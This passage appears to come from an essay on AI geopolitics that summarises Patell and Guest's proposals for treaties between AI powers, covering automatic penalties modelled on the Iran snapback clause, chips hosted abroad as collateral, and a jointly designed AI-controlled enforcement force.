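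*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points to a legal precedent, the "snapback" clause in the UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Once a participant reported a serious failure to comply, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions even though Russia and China rejected the move. An AI treaty could likewise penalize a provider automatically after a missed payment, and the provider would need other states' votes to escape the penalty.

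A software version could fail in more ways. The other power might be unable to check what the software would do, and a false alarm could trigger a punishment that nobody wanted. As Patell and Guest note, developers still can't make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests.

Finally, the two powers could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems. Forethought acknowledges that a world police force strong enough for this job would once have been the greatest prize for anyone who could capture it, but hopes that a jointly designed AI would be tamper-proof and easy to verify. No such force exists, and even a well-designed one could fall under the control of whoever updated its software or supplied its chips. The force would probably also need AI about as advanced as the provider's, which is the kind of AI the treaty is meant to halt.

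Merging some functions of government is more familiar. Members of the European Union combined their trade policy and competition rules, and many adopted a common currency. Two powers that depended on each other in this way would harm themselves by breaking a deal, but European integration took decades.

### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest mainly discuss a narrower promise, that the United States would not use advanced AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They want to make a frightened rival less likely to attack first. A state that gives up frontier AI would need this promise at least as much as its dividend, because a provider that can overrun a country has no need to pay that country a dividend.

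They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and the officials who make the promise may change their minds or lose office. Spending money to demonstrate goodwill doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready. In their formal model, a penalty restrains such a government only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. For example, a penalty of 100 would not restrain a government that stands to gain 500.

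Most measures the United States could take soon are weak on their own. It could give Congress more say over the use of force, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions for its AI models, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest hope that several of these measures together would reassure a rival.

A stronger but more speculative measure is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike an idle cash deposit, the chips could stay there indefinitely because their owner could still use them. The United States might be able to recover them by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same time as its main target, before the host could destroy them.

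The same arrangement could protect a dividend if the renouncing states hosted the chips. Suppose a provider earns 400 a year from its computing power and keeps 30% of that power abroad. Switching those chips off for a month would cost it 10, as much as it would save by missing one dividend payment of 10. The penalty would grow with the provider's income only if the treaty made it move more chips abroad as it built data centres at home. The chips would also need locks that let the host stop them but not use them, since otherwise each host would have a frontier data centre of its own.

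Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. They also think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But most rivals will be much less certain, and modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from going to war. A renouncing state should ask for more, because it has to decide whether to close its AI programme for good, while a rival with doubts can keep its own.
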